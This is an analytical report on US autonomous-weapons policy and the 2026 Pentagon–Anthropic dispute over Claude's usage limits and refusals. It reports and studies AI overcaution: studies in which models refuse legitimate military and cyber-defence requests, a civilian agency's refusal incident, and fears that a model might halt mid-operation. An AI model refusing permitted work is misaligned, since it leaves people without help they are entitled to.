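The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons also gives companies in a hurry a reason to keep the human approval step. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly find and track targets by itself, but an operator makes the final decision to attack, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A drone designed to work only in that way needs no senior review, so it is quicker to buy.

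The boundary is not always clear. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation, which aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for them one by one, it is uncertain whether they are still attacking a group that the operator selected.

### Neither a ban nor a human in the loop

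The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the revision, told reporters when the Pentagon released it that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The senior review can approve such weapons as well as reject them.

The directive does not require a human in the loop either, and never uses the phrase. But a defense official told NOTUS in 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive calls for appropriate human judgment, which a commander could exercise by choosing where and when to release a weapon that then picks its own targets. The United States told the United Nations in 2016 that the standard was deliberately flexible,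 because the right amount of judgment depends on the setting.

The misunderstanding may have led program managers to drop proposals unnecessarily. Horowitz said that one aim of the revision was a common understanding of the directive "both inside and outside the Pentagon", which suggests that some of the department's own staff had misread it. A program manager who thought that autonomous weapons were forbidden would have abandoned a proposal that the three officials might have approved after some paperwork and a wait.

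### How many weapons has it delayed?

The senior review process itself seems to have delayed no weapons in its first seven years. A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), found that no weapon was known to have undergone the review. The Pentagon said the same year that no weapon had yet been required to, according to Breaking Defense.

The Pentagon has disclosed little since then. At a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons. That November, a spokeswoman would not say whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon (Bajak, 2023, *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*). The Pentagon has published no later count and no figures on how long a review takes.

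Without those figures, nobody outside the department can check a claim that the review is too slow. The review might have discouraged some programs from applying, or it might have taken a few weeks for those that did. The absence of cases before 2019 also means that the review hardly constrained American forces in those years, because they were mostly buying exempt weapons.

### The test office

In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, outside the armed services, to judge whether their new weapons work in realistic combat conditions. The services still run the tests, but the director approves the test plans for major programs and reports the results to Congress. Under Directive 3000.09, the director also sets the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons.

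On May 28, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, less than 0.05% of its budget, so speed was probably a stronger motive than money. But Hegseth's memo did not name a weapon that the office had delayed. Another possible motive, CNN reported, was the office's decision shortly before the cuts to oversee testing of Golden Dome, the president's planned missile defense system.

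The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Neither cut repeals a testing requirement. A smaller staff can still approve test plans but has less time to notice when a plan leaves out jamming or civilians.

### The January strategy and the June memorandum

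In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required the Pentagon to put the latest commercial models into use within 30 days of their public release. Under principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020, its AI had to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth used the strategy to redefine responsible AI. He dismissed "utopian idealism" and asked instead for models that answer truthfully, without what he considered ideological tuning, and whose suppliers let the military use them for any lawful purpose.

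The new criteria suit chatbots better than weapons, because a model could meet both and still mistake a truck full of refugees for one full of soldiers. The 2020 principles remain part of Directive 3000.09, so officials reviewing a weapon must apply them for now.

The strategy also set up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board could waive many of the protections for civilians in weapons procurement, because much of that protection is Pentagon policy. Pentagon directives require the senior review of autonomous weapons and the law-of-war review of new weapons, though the duty to obey the law of war would remain even if the board waived these reviews. The board cannot waive operational testing of the largest programs, because Congress requires it by statute. There is no public list of what the board has waived.

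President Donald Trump went further on June 5 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He blamed previous administrations for "undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption" and told agencies to eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. He also rescinded President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its associated guidance, and gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

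The memorandum gives no example of a weapon that the directive delayed, and it does not order an end to the senior review. It calls for rigorous testing, standard test methods and an AI test range. A revised directive could therefore be looser than the old one or about as demanding.

The 90-day deadline for updating the directive, which officials had blamed for slowing others down, passed on September 3. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so the 2023 text appears to be still in force.

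Opinions on the rewrite differ, and not only by party. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast to think about the consequences. Horowitz, who served under Biden, was less worried because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, said any policy on the subject may be out of date within six months.

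### Congress moves the other way

On June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill that would turn much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The Republican majority accepted language that came largely from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

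The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and defines it in more detail. Weapons would have to allow for human supervision, include a way to stop an attack, let people take manual control when something fails, and keep records of how they selected targets. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", a phrase from a provision by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes the provision as a way to keep lethal force under human authority. The draft would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

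Some of these rules would add little burden, such as logging target data, which takes storage and some engineering time. The rule on supervision might be much more burdensome, depending on how the Pentagon interprets it. If a weapon only has to allow for supervision, a drone with a radio link would comply even when the link is down. But if an operator must be able to intervene throughout the mission, the military could not use the drone where the enemy is jamming the radio.

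Putting the review into a statute would protect it from the monthly board and from a new defense secretary's memo. A separate Senate bill, S. 4697, instead defines the Pentagon's responsible AI pathway as the version in effect on January 1, 2025, a year before Hegseth's redefinition.

The fate of the committee's rules was still unsettled in early December, when no final text containing them had been made public. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS wrote about it in the summer. In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still called for robust guardrails in the final version.

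If the rules pass, the shrunken test office would have to check that autonomous weapons work as expected against a capable enemy. Giving more work to fewer people could cause the delays that critics of testing complain about.

The Pentagon, meanwhile, is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programs together, and wants special purchasing powers for it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that a November 30 memo set a December 31 deadline for discussing these powers with Congress, and that the defense secretary could delegate the powers he already has if Congress did not act.

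### Britain's rule

The UK Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, came out in November 2024 and applies to the ministry's use of AI in general, including software that schedules aircraft repairs and software that picks targets. By contrast, the American senior review depends on whether a weapon is autonomous, with or without AI.

A British project team has to assess the ethical risks of its system, record how it will deal with them, and update the assessment for as long as the system is in use. Senior officers in each part of the ministry are responsible for compliance, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. Britain is also a party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires it to review the legality of new weapons. The United States never ratified the protocol but conducts such reviews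 as a matter of policy.

The British rule applies to many more projects, but a low-risk one should pass with modest effort. This resembles the tiers of collateral damage estimation, where an easy case stops at the first level. But project teams make the first assessment of their own risk, and a team with a deadline has a motive to rate it low.

Britain also wants to buy faster. Its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 set a target of three months to sign contracts for rapid purchases of commercial technology and two years for major platforms. The government did not withdraw JSP 936 to meet these targets. There are no public figures on how much time the ethical assessments add, so the British case shows only that a government can try to buy faster without first removing its AI rules, not whether it will succeed.

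### Does slow approval cost lives?

In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years" and said that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect AI. Many in Congress agree that the Pentagon moves too slowly. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon buys new technology.

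An older case supports this view better than the recent memos do. In February 2005, Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 trucks with hulls shaped to deflect the blast of roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not buy such trucks in large numbers until 2007. In the meantime, the bombs killed hundreds of Americans, some of whom would probably have survived in the requested trucks.

But that delay came from Marine headquarters, which preferred to put more armor on the vehicles it had, and not from testers or lawyers. The Pentagon's inspector general later found that officials had mishandled the request. When Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the trucks a priority, testing went ahead alongside production. The episode is good evidence that slow procurement kills people, but it gives little reason to think that dropping safeguards would speed procurement up.

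Critics answer that skipping tests often delays a weapon later. The Pentagon began producing the F-35 fighter before finishing most of the flight testing, then spent more than a billion dollars modifying aircraft it had already bought. Frank Kendall, the department's acting acquisition chief in 2012, called this "acquisition malpractice". The GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) finds that the Pentagon still struggles to deliver weapons quickly and within budget, and argues that requiring mature technology could speed up delivery. In *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), the GAO's Shelby Oakley points to leading companies as a model for developing and testing products.

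During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board later found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, and that many training exercises had already exposed the problem. Nobody had acted on the results of those exercises. Today's senior review would not have helped, because it exempts supervised defenses against missiles and aircraft, such as Patriot.

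The F-35 and Patriot failures came from problems with engineering and identification, and neither program was cutting ethical rules to save time. They are still relevant because the same tests show whether a weapon works and whether it hits the wrong thing, so an office that drops a test as too slow loses information about both.

Whether skipping a test saves time depends on how likely the test is to find a serious fault. If a test takes three months, and a serious fault takes 12 months longer to fix when it is found only after fielding, skipping the test saves time on average only if the chance of such a fault is below one in four. The chance may well be that low for a small update to a proven system, but it could easily be higher for new targeting software. In the GAO's survey, six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in the field. The calculation leaves out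 the people who die waiting for a weapon and those killed by a faulty one, and either number could matter more than the difference in time.

The Pentagon has begun to collect evidence about the risks of delay. In November Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Many of those delays concern matters such as the safety of nearby air traffic, not the law of war. The record will make the risks of delay easier to see, but officials do not have to write down what a denial prevented, such as a jammer interfering with an airliner. The Senate committee's draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in autonomous weapons, which could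 supply some of the missing evidence.

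## Why did the Pentagon object to AI models that refuse requests?

The Pentagon can waive or rewrite most of its own rules on autonomous weapons, but it could not do the same with the limits on commercial AI models, because the models' developers set those limits. In 2026 this led to a public break with the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude was by then running on the military's classified systems.

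Pentagon officials complained that Anthropic forbade certain uses of Claude and that Claude might fail to do what a soldier asked. These complaints concern different safeguards, and it is much easier to measure how much a refusal hinders the military than how much a ban on a use does.

### Contract terms and trained refusals

A supplier can protest, sue or end the contract only if it finds out that a customer has broken a usage limit. A refusal instead comes from the model's training, in which the company rewards the model for declining certain kinds of request, so the finished model declines similar ones. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor would have reported which rule stopped an attack. A language model has no list of rules to check, so neither the buyer nor the supplier can predict exactly what it will decline.

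The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards in the commercial version of Claude: training, software that monitors for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, the monitoring software could only log risk scores, which Anthropic could not see. Anthropic also could not read the Pentagon's prompts, or change or switch off a model once it was deployed, so it had no technical means of enforcing the usage policy.

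Breaching the usage limits therefore could not have made Claude stop working during a battle. Its training could have led it to refuse an officer's question, but the copy that the Pentagon tested beforehand would have had the same training.

### The two forbidden uses

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov in March 2025. Anthropic accepted some military uses, and its terms let the Pentagon use the model to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. But the terms always forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

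The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for everyday AI use, and officials demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two.

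Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's limits on Claude in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. He also wrote that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. The limits, he said, reflected how these particular models behave and were not an attempt to second-guess the military. Anthropic also gave a moral reason, telling the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Better models would resolve the concern about reliability but might not remove the moral objection, so Pentagon officials could reasonably wonder how long the limits would last.

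The Pentagon argued that the law already set the limits. In his January AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for AI contracts, meaning that a supplier adds no constraints beyond those the government already has. Because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, the term would permit the use of Claude in them, which Anthropic thought Claude could not safely handle. It would also permit some surveillance that Anthropic wanted to prevent. For example, agencies can buy records of Americans' movements from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone.

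Officials also had practical complaints. Michael said that at a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a usage limit. If his account is right, the arrangement would have been useless in an emergency. General Lyman Lemnitzer had raised a similar objection to coded locks on nuclear weapons. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any part in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

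The other complaint arose after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Media reports in the court record identified the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Amodei later told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

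### The supply-chain designation

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable". But he said the Pentagon's many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage a system, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile labeling Claude's supplier a danger with forcing it to supply Claude because the model is essential.

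Amodei refused on February 26. The same day, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon was prepared to lose a supplier over two limits that did not restrict anything it planned to do at the time. A buyer may still want to keep those uses available, especially if the threat or the technology could change during the contract.

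On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later, accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations, and told military contractors to end all business with it. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. He signed the formal determination on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

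### The California ruling

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. On August 27, Judge Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims under the older law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing the government's views, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

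The government's thin evidence of danger consisted of a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely abandoned that claim. It conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model and said instead that it did not trust the company. Meanwhile, according to news reports in the record, the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Lin thought this was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage, although one agency may accept a risk that another would not.

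The order also covers the one refusal incident that the government kept citing. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Lin found nothing in the record suggesting that the CDC was dissatisfied with the outcome. The incident shows that refusals can hinder legitimate government work, but it involved neither the military nor the version of Claude that the military used.

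Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier, but she objected to the sweeping penalties. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Michael responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk. He was relying on the designation under the other law, which Lin's ruling did not cover.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

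On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion started from Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual prohibitions. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas held that the law's definition of this risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

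The majority accepted several operational reasons for the exclusion:

- The restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports.
- Hegseth had raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes this passage.
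- Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".
- A clean break spared the Pentagon the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each of its main contractors.

The point about new versions is a good answer to Anthropic's claim that it has no remote off switch. The Pentagon could have kept an old version that it trusted, but it would soon have fallen behind. It could also have tested each new version, as it did before every deployment, but tests that easily catch common refusals can still miss rare ones. If a model declines one in 1,000 requests of some kind, 299 test prompts will miss the problem about 74 percent of the time (0.999²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.74). However, the same concern applies to any supplier that retrains its models, including the ones that replaced Anthropic.

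The majority's last reason describes a real performance penalty. When contract terms are vague, somebody has to decide whether each new use is allowed, and the Pentagon has many contractors. The opinion mentions a dispute over whether the terms barred Claude's use in a military operation that was already under way. Even a limit that never forbids a mission can delay one while a lawyer reviews the terms. Nobody published an estimate of how often this happened.

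At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority then deferred to the Pentagon on national security and left the balancing of risks to the president and the defense secretary, so the judges did not need an estimate of the performance penalty. The ruling establishes that officials may act on a perceived penalty, but it gives little indication of how large the measured penalty is.

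Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that the law is aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor that will enforce terms the Pentagon considers too restrictive poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation (quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026, by CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court). Henderson also warned that Anthropic's successor would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label.

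The two courts agree more than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older and narrower law, but the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. majority found that it had acted because the company refused an essential contract term.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expected the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States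 Department of War*).

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and announced that it had secured its own red lines on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The contract language it published allows use for all lawful purposes, but bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop, this limit adds little to existing prohibitions, and the Pentagon could loosen it by changing its own policy.

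Google followed in April with a classified agreement allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose", according to the technology publication The Information. The agreement reportedly includes a statement that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It reportedly gives Google no right to veto lawful operations, and commits the company to help adjust its safety settings if the government asks.

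The Pentagon was thus willing to sign contracts that mentioned both of Anthropic's concerns, but it objected to wording that would let a supplier forbid something the government considered legal.

Refusals were a separate subject in these negotiations. OpenAI said it would keep control of its safety software, and Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told employees the government would not force the company to make a model do a task it refused. But a few weeks earlier, the Pentagon had sought OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates" for national security work, according to a contract document that was obtained through a public records lawsuit and described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*.

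OpenAI says it rejected the clause and that the final contract does not contain it. The Pentagon also says the phrase appears in no active contract with the company, but a government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not final. A later agreement has a section under the same heading, but the Pentagon blacked out the text. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals but weak evidence that OpenAI promised them.

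The clause did not set a rate or list the requests that a model should answer. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that the clause probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also have meant fewer mistaken refusals. A consumer chatbot that refuses to rank targets for an air strike is doing what its maker intended, but the same refusal would make it useless to an air force planner.

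### How often do models refuse?

The best available figures on military requests come from EdgeRunner AI, a company that sells AI models to the military. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), American veterans wrote 221 queries that a soldier might legitimately ask, and the company counted how many each model answered. The general-purpose models answered between 1.5 percent of the queries (about three) and 66.7 percent (about 147).

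Those numbers are striking, but they are not everyday refusal rates. The company chose queries that models were likely to refuse, such as ones about violence or weapons, and it profits if buyers conclude that ordinary models are unfit for military work. The effect on a particular office depends on how many of its requests resemble the ones in the test. Suppose that a model answers everything else:

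| Share of requests like those in the test | Refusals with the most willing model | Refusals with the most reluctant model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (a supply office, perhaps) | 0.7 percent | 2 percent |
| 50 percent (a team planning raids) | 17 percent | 49 percent |

The shares are invented, but they illustrate that the choice of model matters far more to the team planning raids than to the supply office. Developers with full access to a model can remove most of its refusals, and EdgeRunner reported that doing so made one of its own models only slightly worse at other military tasks.

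Some refusals hinder defenders without protecting anyone. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American college students defend computer networks against attack. Models refused requests containing security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as requests with the same meaning in neutral words. Defenders often need those words to describe the attack they are trying to stop, while an attacker who knows about the problem can avoid them. The models refused about 44 percent of requests for help making a system harder to break into and about 34 percent of requests to analyze malicious software.

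Models refused more often when users said they had authorization. This has some justification, because a model cannot check the claim and criminals make it too, but it means a military user cannot solve the problem by explaining the situation. A person can reword the request and try again in a minute or two, whereas a program that defends a network on its own may leave the task undone.

Both studies measured penalties, but neither counted lost battles or delayed missions, and neither covered Claude Gov. According to the California order, Anthropic said it had heard only praise for Claude's performance from its government customers, apart from the negotiations over usage limits. The government did not dispute this.

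Other obstacles may slow military users more than refusals do. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an anonymous official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's platform, which did not let users build AI agents or connect the model to their email. The twelvefold difference is one person's estimate, and none of it came from a supplier's ethical limits.

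### Answering more is different from obeying the law

A model that rarely refuses requests can still give answers that conflict with the law. ARMOR 2025, a benchmark for military uses of language models, tests models with multiple-choice questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation. It measures accuracy and refusals separately, because a model can answer every question and get many wrong.

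In a hypothetical test of 500 such questions, one model answers all of them and gets 350 right and 150 wrong. Another refuses 100 questions and gets 360 of the rest right and 40 wrong. A buyer who compared only refusal rates would choose the first model, although the second gives slightly more correct answers and far fewer wrong ones. An officer is also more likely to ask a lawyer after a refusal than after a confident wrong answer.

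A model that gets a perfect score for picking the correct rule from a list might still help plan an attack that breaks the rule if an officer tells it to. Refusing would be the right response, but it would count as a fault under a contract that called for minimal refusals without specifying which ones. To measure the performance penalty properly, a tester would need to report separate refusal rates for lawful and unlawful requests. The Pentagon has published no such test for Claude or the models that replaced it.

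### What was a penalty, and what was about who decides?

The complaints against Anthropic can now be sorted by the safeguard they concern and the evidence behind them.

| Complaint | Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude declined requests from government users | Refusal | It happened at a civilian agency that used the commercial version |
| A model could shut down during an operation | Refusal | No public example |
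| Officers would have to call the company for an exception | Usage limit | Michael's account of one meeting |
| Nobody could be sure what the terms allowed | Usage limit | At least one dispute, over an operation abroad |
| The next version could be more restrictive | Refusal | Possible with any supplier, and testing would catch only some of it |
| A company should not limit lawful operations | Usage limit | None needed, since this is a matter of principle |

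Refusals are the part of the Pentagon's complaint that has been measured. General-purpose models decline many legitimate military requests, sometimes because of a single word, and for some units this would be a serious nuisance. The Pentagon's draft clause for OpenAI suggests that its officials took the problem seriously. But refusals did not end the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic. The company had already supplied a version for national security work and had helped when the commercial version hindered the CDC's work.

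Anthropic's usage limits ended the contract, though the harm they did to performance was mostly hypothetical. The Pentagon named no mission that the limits had stopped and said it had no interest in the forbidden uses. Hegseth would still have rejected the contract if Anthropic had removed every refusal from Claude but kept the limits. A company could have kept its contract by accepting "any lawful use", even if its model refused constantly.

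He objected that a private company should not decide what the military may do within the law. Some of the Pentagon's critics partly agree. Khlaaf also worries that corporations make decisions in warfare that are properly a state's responsibility. Anthropic could answer that it was deciding only what its own product was fit for, as a manufacturer does when it sets a truck's maximum load. But a manufacturer can support that figure with a test, whereas Anthropic based its limit on surveillance largely on a judgment about what the law ought to forbid.

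Competition made it easier for the Pentagon to insist, because the military can escape a supplier's usage limit much more easily when three models are good enough than when only one is. Michael said that by September 10 about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, and that users of the Maven targeting system liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better". He gave no figures for that preference, and he had led the failed negotiations. He also called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake, regardless of which company had made it.

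## Are the perceived costs as large as the measured ones?

The dispute over Claude produced many complaints about lost performance but almost no measurements of it. Better evidence comes from surveys of soldiers' and civilians' views on limits to autonomous weapons, and from simulations of how obeying a rule changes a machine's performance. Most of the soldiers surveyed wanted human control and high ethical standards. In the simulations, the effect ranged from a loss of about half the score in one scenario to a slight gain in others, so the belief that safeguards always carry a large performance penalty is probably wrong.

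### What soldiers said they wanted

Ronald Arkin's Army contract paid for an opinion survey as well as the ethical governor. Moshkina and Arkin ran the survey online in 2007 and describe the results in *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*. Of the 430 usable responses, 234 came from people with robotics research experience, 127 from people with military experience and 69 from people with policymaking experience, with some overlap. Another 116 came from members of the public with none of these backgrounds.

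The survey's respondents said in which roles they would accept the use of a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, or an autonomous robot that followed the same rules of engagement as a soldier. Averaged over six roles, 87 percent of the military respondents accepted the soldier, 79 percent the controlled robot and 55 percent the autonomous one. Of these respondents, 58 percent wanted robots to meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, 39 percent the same standards and 3 percent lower ones.

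Moshkina and Arkin also asked whether a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. About 60 percent of the military respondents and 49 percent of the policymakers agreed. The survey included only 69 policymakers, so that gap could easily be due to chance. The question was about unethical orders, while the Pentagon's complaint in 2026 was about models that refuse lawful requests.

The sample was weak because people volunteered after seeing notices in robotics magazines, online groups and the press, and only 13 of the 268 state legislators whom the researchers emailed directly replied. More importantly, the researchers asked only for opinions, so respondents could demand higher standards without saying how many enemy trucks they would let escape to get them.

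Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report a 2019 survey of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy on their willingness to deploy in a combat team with robots at four levels of independence. The vast majority were at least somewhat willing if a human controlled every function, or if the robot performed only some preprogrammed tasks on its own. That share fell to 51.7 percent for a robot that could use force in a predefined area according to preprogrammed decisions. For a fully autonomous weapon, only 13.2 percent were plainly willing.

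Galliott and Wyatt overstate their results when they conclude that a "significant majority" of cadets would refuse to deploy with fully autonomous weapons. In each service, between 42 and 50 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling, so there is a majority only if cadets who were unsure are included.

About 86 percent of the cadets called targeting accuracy an important concern, and 83 percent said the same of safety, but only 26.5 percent called lower costs an important benefit. The question about costs referred to the price of the weapons, not the performance lost to safeguards, and the survey did not ask anyone to give up one for the other.

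It does suggest that *removing* human control could reduce performance. Galliott and Wyatt expect a unit that distrusts a robot to ignore it or leave it behind, and the unit would then lose the robot's capabilities. But almost all the cadets were between 18 and 24, and few had seen combat. They might feel differently after a month of fighting beside a reliable machine.

### Putting a price on human control

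A preference is better evidence of behavior if the person has to give something up for it. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023) asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations force about to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. Respondents chose between a drone whose human pilot picks the target and an autonomous drone that picks its own. The survey gave each group different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents.

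With no information about that risk, only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. When both drones had the same risk, the odds of choosing it (the number who chose it divided by the number who did not) roughly doubled, which implies a share of about 13 percent. When the autonomous drone was modestly more accurate than the piloted one, the odds rose another tenfold, which implies about 60 percent. Making it much more accurate had little further effect.

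Most respondents therefore wanted a human pilot when it made no difference to accuracy, but most gave the pilot up for a modest gain in accuracy. However, lower accuracy meant more civilian deaths, so respondents were weighing one ethical concern against another. The choice did not test whether people would give up human control to hit more enemies.

Galliott and Wyatt summarize a 2016 experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 percent to 27 percent when respondents were told that the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. The respondents were members of the public, who don't decide which weapons the military buys.

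*Algorithmic Aversion?* also asked 300 other Americans to guess the risk of misidentification. The average guess was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. These respondents therefore expected the safeguard of a human pilot to improve accuracy rather than reduce it.

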